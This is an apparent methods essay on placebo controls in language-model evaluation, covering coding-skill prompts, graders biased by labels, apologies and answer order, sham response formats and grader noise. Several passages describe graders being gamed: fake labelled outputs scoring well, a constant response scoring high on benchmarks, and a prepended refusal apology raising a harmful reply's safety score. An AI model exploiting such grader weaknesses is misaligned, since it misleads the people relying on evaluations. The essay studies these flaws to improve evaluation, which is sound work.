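The problems came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python exercises with an average of 764 tests each. An answer counts as correct only if its function passes every test. İşcan ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 163 of the exercises, leaving out one with a faulty test. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model small enough to fit on a laptop, ran on all 164.

| Arm | Sonnet 4.6, one answer | Qwen 0.5B, one answer | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight |
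|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 95.1% | 5.5% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | not measured | 56.7% |
| Full skill | 95.7% | 37.2% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | not measured | 54.3% |

The preregistered prediction for Sonnet was that the full skill would raise its score by at least 5 points over no skill, but the gain was 0.6. Sonnet solved 155 problems without the skill, and the remaining eight were worth only 4.9 points, so even a perfect score would have missed the target. İşcan rightly calls the result a ceiling-limited non-detection.

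The four arms meet the study's standard for equivalence because the 95% interval for every pairwise difference lies within 5 points of zero. But the no-skill baseline was too high for any arm to beat it by 5 points, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems. Sonnet also ran inside Claude Code, a coding agent that may add its own instructions, so the no-skill arm may have had some scaffold too.

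An early pilot had put the full skill 14 points ahead. It used seven problems, so the whole lead was one problem.

### The small model gained as much from headings

Qwen had plenty of room to improve. It attempted each problem eight times, once by always choosing the most probable next token (a "greedy" answer) and seven times with some randomness. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed.

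The model solved 93 problems with the full skill and 57 without it. The skill led to 43 new solutions and lost 7 earlier ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0000002). With only the skill's headings, the model also solved 93. With the placebo it solved 89, so general programming advice accounted for 32 of the 36 additional solutions.

The content effect was therefore 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 9.2 and a p-value of 0.60. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* had defined success as a 5-point advantage over the placebo. The observed effect fell short of that, but the interval includes it. The full skill and the headings solved the same number of problems, but each solved 12 that the other did not. The interval for the difference between their scores runs from −6.1 to 6.1 points, just too wide to establish equivalence within 5 points. İşcan therefore reports no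 clear difference between the arms but does not claim that they are equivalent.

Best-of-eight scores also don't reflect what a user gets, because someone has to run the tests to find the passing answer. A user who could do that for every program would need the model's judgement much less. The study gives single-answer figures only for no skill (5.5%) and the full skill (37.2%), so it is unknown whether the headings or the placebo would match that larger gain.

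İşcan tested whether the small model, Qwen, could pick the best of its own answers. Qwen rated its eight full-skill attempts using the Popperian rubric, and its top choice passed 25.6% of the time, no better than a random pick (26.8%). In 60% of cases, Qwen chose the answer in the same position in the list. Always taking the greedy answer, without any rating, would have passed 37.2% of the time.

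### A consistent grader that rewarded labels

Before using unit tests, İşcan had evaluated outputs with the more common method, a language model with a rubric. Sonnet 4.6 scored the outputs without being told which condition had produced them. Its scores were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.959, where 1 means that repeated scores of the same output agree perfectly.

İşcan then gave Sonnet a fake output that contained the skill's severity labels but no code and no procedure. Sonnet awarded it 10 of 20 points for substance. Genuine outputs from the version of the skill with the severity formula averaged 14.0, so the fake earned 71% of that average, just above the preregistered alarm threshold of 70%. A score of 9 would not have triggered the alarm. The comparison with the no-skill arm is more worrying, because the fake scored more than twice as much as genuine outputs without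 the labels, which averaged 4.62.

Repeating the grading could not have revealed this flaw, because a grader that always gives ten points for the right headings will produce the same scores every time. High reliability shows that the scores contain little random noise, but they can still be consistently wrong. The fake output works as a negative control on the grader because its true quality is known to be nil. It is also easy to make. A safety team could run the same test with a reply made only of reassurances, since a grader may favour safety-sounding language in the same way.

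Using several graders would have raised some suspicion here, because the scores from Sonnet, Opus and Haiku agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, was 0.544, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions.

On the rubric, the average score rose with every layer of the skill, from 4.62 with none to 9.11 with headings, 13.22 with a numbered procedure, 14.00 with the severity formula and 14.38 with everything. The HumanEval+ unit tests showed no similar rise, and the headings did as well as the full skill. The rubric scores alone would have made the full skill look like a great improvement. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because the rubric stage used three hand-written cases and several models.

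Some of the gain in rubric score may be legitimate. A rubric can award points for stating assumptions and listing test cases, and a model that follows a numbered procedure will do more of both. But an answer can deserve those points and still contain a broken function. Unit tests check whether the function returns the right values, so they are better evidence of whether the skill produces better code, as claimed.

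### Did structure help, or did more answers become gradable?

İşcan concludes that scaffold structure caused the small model's gain. Using Popper's vocabulary doesn't raise a unit-test score, so the rubric's flaw can't explain the gain. But the evaluation software had to extract the required function from the code block in each reply before the tests could run. If it couldn't, the attempt scored zero, however good the code was.

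The headings arm had an output contract and the no-skill arm had none. The headings may have made the small model organise its work and write better functions. Or the model may already have been able to write many of those functions, and the contract may have led it to present them in a form the software could read, which would be a scoring artefact.

The no-skill score is suspiciously low. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model 57.3% on HumanEval+, a benchmark that developers normally report with one answer per problem. İşcan's no-skill arm scored 5.5% with one answer and 34.8% with eight. With the full skill, eight attempts reached 56.7%, close to the reported figure. This suggests that something lowered the no-skill score and that part of the "gain" came from undoing that effect. Differences in the prompt, the software that served the model or the extraction could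 all be responsible, so the comparison does not prove that extraction was at fault.

The pattern across attempts is weak evidence for the same conclusion. If every problem in the no-skill arm had a 5.5% chance of passing on each attempt, eight attempts would solve 1 − 0.945⁸, or about 36%, of problems. The actual figure was 34.8%. This even spread is what one would expect if chance differences in format decided which attempts counted. Ability usually produces a less even spread, because a weak model tends to solve the same easy problems repeatedly. With the full skill, attempts passed 24.9% of the time on average, which would have solved about 90% of problems in eight attempts if spread evenly, but only 56.7% were solved. The no-skill calculation is rough because it applies the greedy answer's success rate to the seven random attempts, which may have done better.

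A follow-up, *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026), provides evidence on the other side. It tested 26 ways for small models to select, check or repair their own programs after writing them, and none beat taking the first attempt that passed the visible tests. Better code extraction did raise accuracy. The standard software had been discarding correct programs because the function had the wrong name (such as Add instead of add), the code was mixed with prose, or the marks around the code block were malformed. Fixing this raised one model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, from 29 solved problems to 41 on HumanEval+, with no losses.

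For the two Qwen models in the follow-up, one of them the same 0.5B size, the fix recovered only one to four problems per benchmark, and the gains were not significant. If the follow-up's prompts and extractor behaved like those of the no-skill arm, which they may not have, programs lost in extraction could explain only a small part of the 36-problem gap. Better extraction also can't recover a function the model never wrote in full. A small model given only a function's first line and description might reply with only the body. An output contract could fix that and give the user a more usable answer without making the model better at programming.

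İşcan has released the raw outputs, so anyone could investigate this without running the model again. The first step is to count the unextractable attempts in each arm, which the paper lists as still to be done. The second is to run the more tolerant extractor on all 5,248 attempts and recount the solved problems. This would show how much of the gain came from newly parsed answers and how much from newly correct ones.

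Another useful arm would replace the skill with a single sentence asking for the complete function in one code block. The original run took about 3.7 hours on a laptop, so this arm, with 1,312 attempts, should take about an hour. If it solved around 93 problems, the format request would be enough to explain the headings' gain.

The comparison between the full skill and the headings is less affected by this problem because both had the same output contract. Whatever raised both scores, the Popperian procedure added no measurable further gain.

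### Irrelevant text in a data-science study

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used a placebo much closer to inert. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Each skill's placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies, with the same layout and a length within 1% of the skill's in tokens. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times each, and the majority result counted.

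The models passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the skill and 66.9% with the office-supply guide. The content effect was 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), and the placebo lift was −1.4 points (95% interval −3.4 to 0.6). Huang's models did not show the large benefit that İşcan's small model got from almost any added text. Most of them were far stronger and had less to gain from being told how to lay out an answer.

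On data cleaning, the skill lowered the pass rate from 57.1% to 50.8%. Huang cautiously suggests that generic advice in the skill conflicted with the task. In one case, the task said to replace missing ages with the median, the skill's notes recommended carrying the previous value forward, and the model followed the notes. But the placebo, an office-supply guide with no advice about missing values, also lowered the rate, to 52.4%. About three-quarters of the average loss therefore appeared without any conflicting advice. The numbers are small, with net losses of 8 and 6 out of 126 pairs of task and model, but without the placebo the conflict would have looked like a much better explanation.

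The study had no positive control, such as a skill written by an expert for these tasks and known to help. The benefit of such a skill might have been hard to detect on this benchmark, because without a skill 28 tasks had pass rates above 80% and 11 had rates below 30%, leaving 17 with reasonable room to move either way. The intervals rule out a large average benefit, but not one of a point or two.

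Format errors are less of a concern here than in İşcan's study. Huang reviewed tasks that passed in one condition and failed in another, and attributed the failures to real mistakes. However, when Huang added a sentence telling models to put the task ahead of the skill, most of the new failures were errors of format or output discipline. Exact-match checks can produce such failures, so each new arm needs the same review.

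### Placebos for self-repair

İşcan went on to use placebos in studies of self-repair, where a model sees its failed program and tries again. One of these, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), did find a content effect. It took 290 cases in which a small model had failed all eight of its first attempts, and gave the model four more attempts under each of several conditions. Some prompts showed the failed code with facts from the failed test run, and the placebo replaced those facts with the same number of generic bullet points.

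The facts led to a net 15 more solved cases than the placebo (p = 0.0041 after correction for multiple tests), so this kind of comparison can detect content that helps small models when the effect is large enough. The result should be treated with caution because it reversed in a small separate sample, and the two texts differed in exact length and in how many numbers they contained.

Even if the effect is real, it gives developers no reason to use the feedback. Fresh attempts that never saw the failed code solved 26 cases, and so did attempts with the code and the facts. The reported differences imply that the placebo solved 11 and the failed code alone solved 8. In the terms used earlier, the lift over fresh attempts was zero, the sum of a placebo lift of −15 and a content effect of +15. Showing a small model its own broken code seems to have made it solve fewer cases, and adding the facts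 only made up the loss. A placebo comparison can show that content matters, but a developer also needs the plain baseline to decide whether to use that content.

*Form, Not Content?*, the later study in which the placebo was ahead both times, compared learned advice in the prompt with two placebos. The model solved 10 problems with the advice, 12 with a placebo that had the error facts blanked out, and 8 with a placebo that gave error facts from a different problem. Whether the advice came out ahead therefore depended on the placebo, though neither difference was significant. For the version trained into the model's weights, the placebo used the same error descriptions matched to the wrong tasks, and the real training did no better than no training.

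The results table shows 4 disagreements between the trained version and its placebo, fewer than the 6 to 8 given in the paper's text. With only 4, an exact test cannot reach the 5% level even if all of them favour the same arm. In the prompt comparison, the placebo led the advice by 5 points. With 6 disagreements, the 90% interval runs from about 15 points in the placebo's favour to 5 in the advice's, and with 8 it is wider. If the arms were truly equal and kept disagreeing at these rates, a study would need roughly 500 to 700 problems for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

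## Graders that reward a placebo

İşcan could run unit tests to check whether a program worked. Most safety questions have no such test, so a language model often does the grading. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) studies one of these questions, whether training can teach a model to say that the evidence for a claim is too weak to act on. The placebo arm showed that the study's automatic rubric was too generous. It marked 56.2% of the placebo model's answers correct, while raters who could not see which model had written each answer marked only 5.0% correct.

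### Training on shuffled answers

Each test prompt gives the model a role, a numerical claim with a statistical flaw, and an instruction to act on the analysis. One such flaw is survivorship bias, where the data leave out the cases that failed. The prompt never asks whether the claim is sound. To be correct, the model must refuse to act on the claim or qualify it. The requested plan with a disclaimer at the end counts as a failure.

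Yin compared four models of the same size. Two were existing models, the baseline Qwen2.5-14B and a general-purpose reasoning model. The third was Qwen2.5-14B after training on 1,063 prompts paired with good answers, followed by reinforcement learning that made answers more likely if an automatic grader scored them highly.

The fourth model, the placebo, went through the same two stages, but Yin shuffled the first-stage answers so that they no longer matched the prompts. The placebo therefore learned from the same vocabulary, tone and layout as the trained model, but it could not learn from the pairs which answer suited which claim.

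Masked raters judged 40 answers from each model. They passed 25% of the baseline's answers, 10% of the reasoning model's, 100% of the trained model's and 5% of the placebo's. The trained model's lift over the baseline is therefore 75 points, the placebo's is −20, and the content effect, which is the difference between them, is 95. Yin had expected the placebo to stay within 10 points of the baseline, but learning from mismatched answers made the model worse. The 75-point lift is the better measure of what the training achieved, because the content effect also includes the placebo's 20-point drop.

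The 40 answers per model came from only eight prompt templates, and the training prompts came from the same task families. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model would detect a new kind of flaw.

### What may have misled the automatic grader

Yin reports the gap between 56.2% and 5.0% but doesn't explain it. The automatic score of 56.2% is consistent with 90 correct answers out of the 160 that the placebo model wrote. If 90 were correct, a random sample of 40 would almost never contain only two correct answers (5.0%), so chance doesn't explain the gap.

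The shuffled answers may have taught the placebo to sound as if it were refusing, whatever the claim. The automatic rubric sorted answers by whether they declared the evidence insufficient, refused or accepted the claim, so a refusal that named the wrong flaw could have passed. On sound claims, where refusing is a mistake, the automatic grader counted 91.1% of the placebo's answers as refusals, against 8.9% for the baseline. If the placebo had really refused nearly everything, the raters should have passed most of its answers to the flawed claims. They passed 5%, so many of the "refusals" may not have been real, though the model may also have behaved differently on the two sets of prompts.

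The second stage of training may have contributed too. Yin shuffled the example answers but didn't change which behaviour was to be rewarded for each prompt, so the placebo was still being trained to satisfy the automatic grader. The 56.2% seems to come from that grader. This stage lasted only 60 steps, so its effect may have been small. Comparing the grader's scores for the placebo before and after this stage would give an estimate of the effect.

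The raters also answered a slightly different question, which was whether the response correctly treated the claim as unsupported. This stricter wording, rather than better judging, may explain part of the gap. The same raters could apply the old rubric to the same 40 answers to find out how much.

### Raters of unknown identity

Yin's remedy was to replace the automatic grader with two separate rating sessions for the main results. The raters saw only the final text, without the model's reasoning or any label for the arm, and agreed on all 160 answers.

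The raters were language models, and Yin did not record which ones. Both sessions may have used the same model, in which case their agreement is little more than a repeat measurement. İşcan's rubric grader was also highly consistent, but it gave half marks to bare headings. On another set of 150 answers in Yin's study, the two sessions agreed on only 100 because they used different thresholds. Yin has not released the raw outputs, so nobody outside the project can check the ratings.

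The 5.0% is therefore a second estimate of unknown accuracy. It is more believable than the 56.2% because the placebo's examples could not have taught it when to refuse, but a person should have read those 40 answers.

The trained model's result depends less on the faulty grader, because the model already passed on all 40 answers after the first stage, before it received any reward from that grader. The evidence that it had not learned to refuse everything is weaker. The automatic grader found false refusals on only 3 of 281 sound claims, but the masked raters rechecked only 18 of those answers. They found no false refusals in one session and one in the other.

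### An apology in front of an unchanged reply

The arms in Yin's study produced different answers, but other researchers have tested graders on fixed responses, as in the regrading of the chatbot's replies. In an extreme version from 2024, Zheng and colleagues got high scores on automatic benchmarks with a constant response that ignored the question.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety graders. They started with 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and 2,303 pairs of replies that people had compared for safety. They added features that should not affect the verdict: an apology at the start, a made-up source, a friendly closing offer of help, or longer wording with the same meaning. They also swapped the order of the two replies.

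The apology read "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The harmful reply then followed in full.

In the first test, the grader compared each reply with a copy that had the added feature, and the right answer was always a tie. In the second, it compared replies from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its replies gained the feature. The table gives results for six of the graders. Positive numbers mean the grader favoured the reply with the apology or the reply shown first.

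| Grader | Agreement with people | Apology, reply against its copy | Apology, two models' replies | Order, two models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 98%, comes from the first test, where the replies differ only in the apology and even a slight preference can decide every comparison. In the second test, the replies differ in other ways too, so the same preference matters only where the grader was close to undecided, and the largest shift was 15 points. The first test is good for finding a bias, but the second gives a better estimate of how much that bias could distort a benchmark. A 15-point shift could still account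 for most of the 18-point lift in the chatbot example.

Swapping the order of the two answers moved some win rates even further, but an evaluator can deal with that by grading each pair in both orders and averaging. Apologies have no equally simple fix, because removing one may remove part of a real refusal.

Several graders marked replies down for made-up sources, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count as a bias. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because a false citation can make a conspiracy theory more convincing.

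How often a grader agreed with people was a poor guide to these biases. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human verdicts most often but still strongly preferred replies with apologies, while Command R Plus was among the worst on agreement and was barely affected by them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest this is because a grader can agree with people just by checking for an apology if most safe replies in the human-labelled set contain one. All of these graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe current models, but the test is easy to repeat on whichever grader a team uses now.

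### What a panel of graders fixed

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined graders into panels that decided by majority vote. One panel had the larger model from each family and another had the smaller ones. A third, called "Strong", had three members chosen for their good individual results and opposing biases.

The Strong panel was much less sensitive to the added features than most single graders, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best individual score. It still favoured apologies and was affected by order. A majority vote was unlikely to cancel the bias towards apologies, because nine of the 11 graders preferred them in the first test, including two of the panel's three members, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet.

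The researchers also chose the panel's members using results from the same tests they then used to judge it, so its advantage may be smaller on new data. A team should choose a panel's members using one set of replies and test the panel on another.

### Labels that carry no information

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) measured what can happen without masking. They asked five small open-weight models to compare pairs of summaries, 1,000 times each, and varied only the labels attached to the texts. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

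Some labels named the type of system that had supposedly written each summary, and these were either correct or swapped. Others were placebo labels, which were credible-looking badges that carried no information.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a mitigation they call Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It must then score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes, before giving a verdict.

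| Grader | Direct verdict: wins for summary 1, no labels | Wins, placebo labels | Wins, swapped labels | Mitigation: ties, no labels | Ties, placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 960 | 800 | 937 | 928 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 680 | 760 | 924 | 917 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 824 | 816 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 230 | 750 | 885 | 879 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 920 | 1,000 | 897 | 890 |

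A meaningless badge shifted the direct verdicts of three of the five graders from an almost even split to near-unanimity. Under the mitigation, most verdicts were ties and the badges had little effect.

The cause of the graders' preference is less clear. If they had followed the meaning of the labels, swapping the labels should have reversed their preferences, but all five still favoured summary 1. The presence of any label may have triggered another bias, such as a preference for the first item. The direct-verdict graders also never returned a tie, although the prompt allowed it, so a slight bias could decide hundreds of close pairs. In a separate check with two identical texts under different labels, the graders returned ties in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases.

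An intermediate method told the grader to consider the four criteria but did not make it finalize its notes first, and this did not protect against labels. Gemma's ties fell from 840 without labels to 240 with the placebo badges. A detailed rubric may therefore do little good if the grader can fill it in to suit a preference it already has.

### Two responses with no difference

The identical-text check is a null comparison, in which a grader compares two responses of equal quality and the experimenter counts how often the grader prefers one. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the small signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

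In their main experiment, two graders compared duplicates of 102 responses from a public benchmark, under a neutral instruction and a strict one. They expressed no preference in any of the four sets. This doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. When a grader makes no errors on n independent pairs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 2.9% for 102 pairs. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes at least 59 pairs without an error. When Usami and colleagues repeated the test with other graders, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, preferred one of two duplicates twice under the neutral instruction. Its observed rate was only 2%, but the upper limit was 6%, so it failed the study's requirement of staying below 5%.

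Exact duplicates are an easy test because the grader only has to detect that the texts match. For a harder test, the team wrote 96 small programming items, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. They confirmed the equivalence by running the programs on every permitted input. Three graders compared the two correct programs in both orders, under both instructions, and declared a tie every time. But the items came from eight simple templates, so the result may not hold for longer code, let alone safety advice.

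A grader that shows no bias on duplicates can still be biased by features that the duplicates don't have. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test, GPT-4o showed no net preference for either position when the two replies were identical, but it favoured the version with an apology by 83 points. The null pairs for a safety harness should therefore include that harness's incidental features, such as the chatbot's opening sentence.

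### Grading the same response twice

Graders can also give different verdicts on the same response. Developers usually try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks each word) to zero. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this precaution on safety-evaluation software published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On responses near the pass mark, verdicts disagreed in up to about 50% of cases across 20 identical runs.

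Setting the temperature to zero reduced changes between runs, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Tamba studied borderline items on purpose, so this is not an error rate for a whole benchmark. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer offer the setting.

The effect of lowering the temperature varies by grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1.0 to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The grader in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) was steadier, with the standard deviation of its repeated scores falling from 1.01 to 0.07.

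The remaining variation comes largely from how providers run their models. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and what else is in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. In the same experiment, software designed to remove the batch effect made all 1,000 outputs identical.

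Random changes in a grader's verdicts mostly cancel out in an average. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their graders at temperature zero, up to 5.7% of individual verdicts changed, but no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. These changes matter more when two arms are compared item by item. At 5.7%, regrading the same 100 replies would produce about six disagreements, and McNemar's test would count them like any other disagreements. An experimenter can measure this noise by grading one arm twice before comparing it with another.

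### Whether the grader notices a real difference

A grader that always answered "tie" would pass every null comparison and ignore every label, but it would be useless. A positive control checks for this by giving the grader pairs in which one response is known to be better.

Tapwal and colleagues' mitigation needs this check. It produced ties on 82% to 94% of near-equal summaries, as it should, but the paper doesn't show that graders using it still choose the better summary when one is clearly better. Graders almost always preferred language-model summaries to those from older extraction software, but the paper doesn't report whether they were using the mitigation.

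Usami and colleagues ran both checks on the same graders. In the programming study, all three graders nearly always picked the correct program over the faulty one. Qwen3.8 did so in 95% to 96% of comparisons and gpt-oss-120b in all of them. Since the same graders had rated the equivalent programs as tied, they were neither choosing at random nor calling everything a tie.

On the public benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on duplicates under either instruction, but its performance on the labelled comparisons differed. The number of comparisons in which it chose the response labelled as better fell from 168 of 204 under the neutral instruction to 120 under the strict one, mainly because its ties rose from 1 to 67. Its wrong choices also fell, from 35 to 16, so an evaluator who minds a wrong verdict much more than a missed one might still prefer the strict instruction. Someone measuring a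 harness's lift probably would not, because the extra ties could hide a real improvement.

A grader can also pass overall and still be weak in one area. On a further 485 pairs, another Qwen model passed both checks. Under the strict instruction, it agreed with the benchmark's labels in 80% of comparisons, but in only 38% of those that tested whether a response had followed precise instructions. A safety team that reports separate scores for self-harm, misinformation and other categories would need to test the grader on known differences in each category. It should also add the harness's opening sentence to some of the worse responses, to check that the grader still marks them down.

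## Three sham versions of one response format

A formula can reward incidental features, just as a language model grader can. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, scored answers with a similarity formula, then used three placebos, which they call shams, to find out what had raised the score.

A language model asked the same question ten times may give different advice each time. Lee and Park suspect that models fail to separate what the user told them from what they have inferred. Their response format therefore makes the model fill in five fields: the facts of the situation, its own inferences (the "heuristics"), a code for the emotion involved, a code for the chosen action, and a reason. The fields are in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. The paper discloses that one of them has applied for patents on the method.

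Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI answered eight questions about a student's daily life, in Korean, ten times each. The questions had no correct answers, so the study measures only consistency, and a model that made the same bad choice ten times would get a perfect score.

### How a form can raise a similarity score

For the first measure, software turns each of the K answers to a question into a list of 768 numbers, eᵢ, that represents its meaning. If ē is the average of those lists, scaled to length 1, then

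similarity index = (1/K) Σ cos(eᵢ, ē)

The index is 1 when all the answers have the same representation. Lee and Park call it "semantic integrity".

The second measure, the decision flip rate, ignores wording. It pairs answers from a first turn with answers from a second turn and counts how often the chosen action changes:

flip rate = pairs with different actions / all matched pairs

A rigid form could raise the similarity index in two ways without helping the model to reason. Every answer contains the same field names and brackets, so the answers look more alike even if their contents differ, which would be a scoring artefact. A form also leaves less room for digressions, so the contents themselves may become more uniform, whatever the fields are called. That would be a non-specific effect, an explanation Lee and Park call "compression".

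The artefact had appeared in an earlier experiment in the same paper. Plain JSON, with no sorting into facts and inferences, raised the index from 0.960 to 0.977. When Lee and Park removed the field names and punctuation before computing the index, the gain disappeared. Asking for the sorting in ordinary prose raised the index to 0.981, and that gain remained after the same treatment.

### What each sham kept

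All three shams kept the JSON layout, and Lee and Park say they matched the real format's number of fields and approximate length. They differed in what the fields asked for. One used words unrelated to the decision, such as "animal" and "weather". Another used words that describe the scene, such as "time" and "place", and the third used meaningless symbols.

| Arm | Fields | Similarity index | Share of the real format's lift | Flip rate |
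|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format | None | 0.9521 | 0% | 0.080 |
| Irrelevant words | Colour, animal, weather, food, mood | 0.9616 | 43% | 0.082 |
| Scene words | Time, place, participant, activity, object | 0.9623 | 46% | 0.419 |
| Symbols | V, W, X, α and similar | 0.9617 | 44% | 0.116 |
| Real format | Fact, heuristic, emotion, action, reason | 0.9741 | 100% | 0.069 |

The real format raised the similarity index from 0.9521 to 0.9741, a gain of 0.0220. The shams gained 0.0098 on average, about 44% of that. The remaining 0.0122 is the effect of the format's content. Lee and Park round the split to 45% for structure and 55% for content.

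The 44% may not reflect any change in behaviour. Lee and Park computed the sham scores from raw answers that still contained the field names, and they don't report scores with the names removed. In the earlier experiment, removing the names eliminated the whole gain from plain JSON.

The split is also imprecise. After correction for ten comparisons, only the scene-word sham, of the three shams, scored significantly higher than no format (p = 0.015, compared with 0.094 and 0.166 for the other two). The real format scored significantly higher than the two shams that used words, but not significantly higher than the symbol sham (p = 0.095).

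### Why one sham would not have been enough

Any one of the shams would have given much the same estimate for similarity, but the conclusion about flip rate would have depended on which sham was used.

The real format's flip rate is 0.069 in every comparison, but its apparent benefit depends on the sham. A researcher who used only the irrelevant-word sham would have found that filling in a pointless form barely affects decisions (a flip rate of 0.082, against 0.080 with no format) and that the real format lowers the flip rate by 0.013 compared with the sham. With only the symbol sham, the reduction would have been 0.047, or about 41%. With only the scene-word sham, it would have been 0.350, and the researcher could have reported that separating facts from inferences prevents five out of six reversals. Compared with no format, the real format lowers the flip rate by only 0.011.

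The scene-word sham is a poor substitute for an inert form because it seems to make decisions less stable. Eleven of the 12 models reversed their decisions more often with it than with no format. Lee and Park hypothesize that when a model is shown its earlier answer again, labels such as "morning" and "school" look like new circumstances and prompt it to reconsider. The field called "activity" might also have been confusing, since the model had to choose an action as well. Reading a sample of the reversed decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

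A researcher with one sham and no plain baseline could not have noticed the problem. The baseline shows that the scene words raised the flip rate, and the other shams show that forms don't generally raise it as much. Averaging the three shams would also hide the problem, because their mean flip rate of 0.206 doesn't describe any of them.

A panel also makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison. If a team claims that its harness's content matters, the harness should beat every placebo meant to be inert. The team has to name those placebos before seeing the scores. Otherwise it can drop an inconvenient one, or a critic can keep adding placebos until one ties with the harness by luck. Testing against a panel also takes more benchmark items than testing against a single placebo, because requiring a win in every comparison makes a real effect easier to miss.

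### Does the rest of the gain come from the content?

Lee and Park argue that compression can't explain the format's benefits. They reason that if a form simply narrowed what a model could write, it would also narrow the choice of actions, so similarity should rise and flips fall together. The shams raised similarity without reducing flips, and only the real format improved both.

This argument rules out less than claimed. Repeated field names make answers look alike without affecting the chosen action, so a scoring artefact would produce the same pattern seen with the shams. A form can also make a model's explanations more uniform while its choice between two actions varies as much as before.

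More seriously, the claim that the real format improved both measures relies on scores from two different conditions. When the models answered without seeing an earlier answer, the real format's similarity was 0.974 and its flip rate was 0.385. When they saw their first answer before answering again, its similarity was 0.966 and its flip rate was 0.069. The comparison with the shams uses the 0.974 similarity from the first condition and the 0.069 flip rate from the second.

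It is also unclear which condition the other arms belong to. A note to the results labels them "single-turn", but the explanation for the scene-word sham depends on the models having seen their earlier answers. If the note is right, the comparable flip rate for the real format is 0.385, which is close to the worst sham and almost five times the rate with no format. If the shams involved a second turn, the right flip rate is 0.069, but the matching similarity score may be 0.966. In that case the shams would account for about 70% of the lift instead of 44%.

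Even at face value, the 0.011 advantage in flip rate is fragile. Half the models never flipped, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 64.4% of the time with the real format. It accounts for more than three-quarters of the 12-model average, so a modest change in its behaviour could erase the advantage or multiply it.

Lee and Park left out a thirteenth model, GPT-4.1 mini, mainly because OpenAI had announced its retirement just before they collected their data. Its flip rate was 67.9% with no format, about 90% with each sham and 28.1% with the real format. Including this one model would have more than tripled the format's advantage over no format, from 0.011 to about 0.04, so leaving it out made the format look less effective.

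Lee and Park ran the shams on 23 and 24 April 2026 but compared their similarity scores with those of answers collected in mid-March for two other experiments. In their earlier test of plain JSON, the same 12 models had scored 0.960 with no format and 0.985 with the full one, against 0.952 and 0.974 in this comparison. These differences of 0.008 and 0.011 between experiments are about as large as the two effects that the shams were meant to separate. If all the arms had run together, a shift affecting every arm would have cancelled out. Because the shams ran separately, a shift in their scores would look like an effect of their fields.

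Even if the remaining gain of 0.012 is real, it might not come from separating facts, inferences and emotions. In the "fact" field, the model lists details that are already in the question. Ten answers that begin with the same details will be similar whatever the model infers next, even after the field names are removed. The scene-word sham partly controls for this, because times and places also come from the question, but a few words repeat much less of the question than a list of facts does.

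The shams may also have removed more than the sorting. The real format has five fields, including an action and a reason, while the two shams that use words have five fillers. If the fillers replaced every field, the models in those arms did not have to write a reason, and that alone could affect similarity.

Two more arms would help. One would require only the facts, the action and the reason, to test whether repeating the question is enough. The other would use headings such as options, costs and deadlines, which are useful for decisions but don't separate facts from guesses. The earlier result with sorting in ordinary prose is good evidence that the instructions do more than add brackets. But that test had no placebo of its own, so it can't show that these particular categories matter.

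### Breaking the link and keeping the shape

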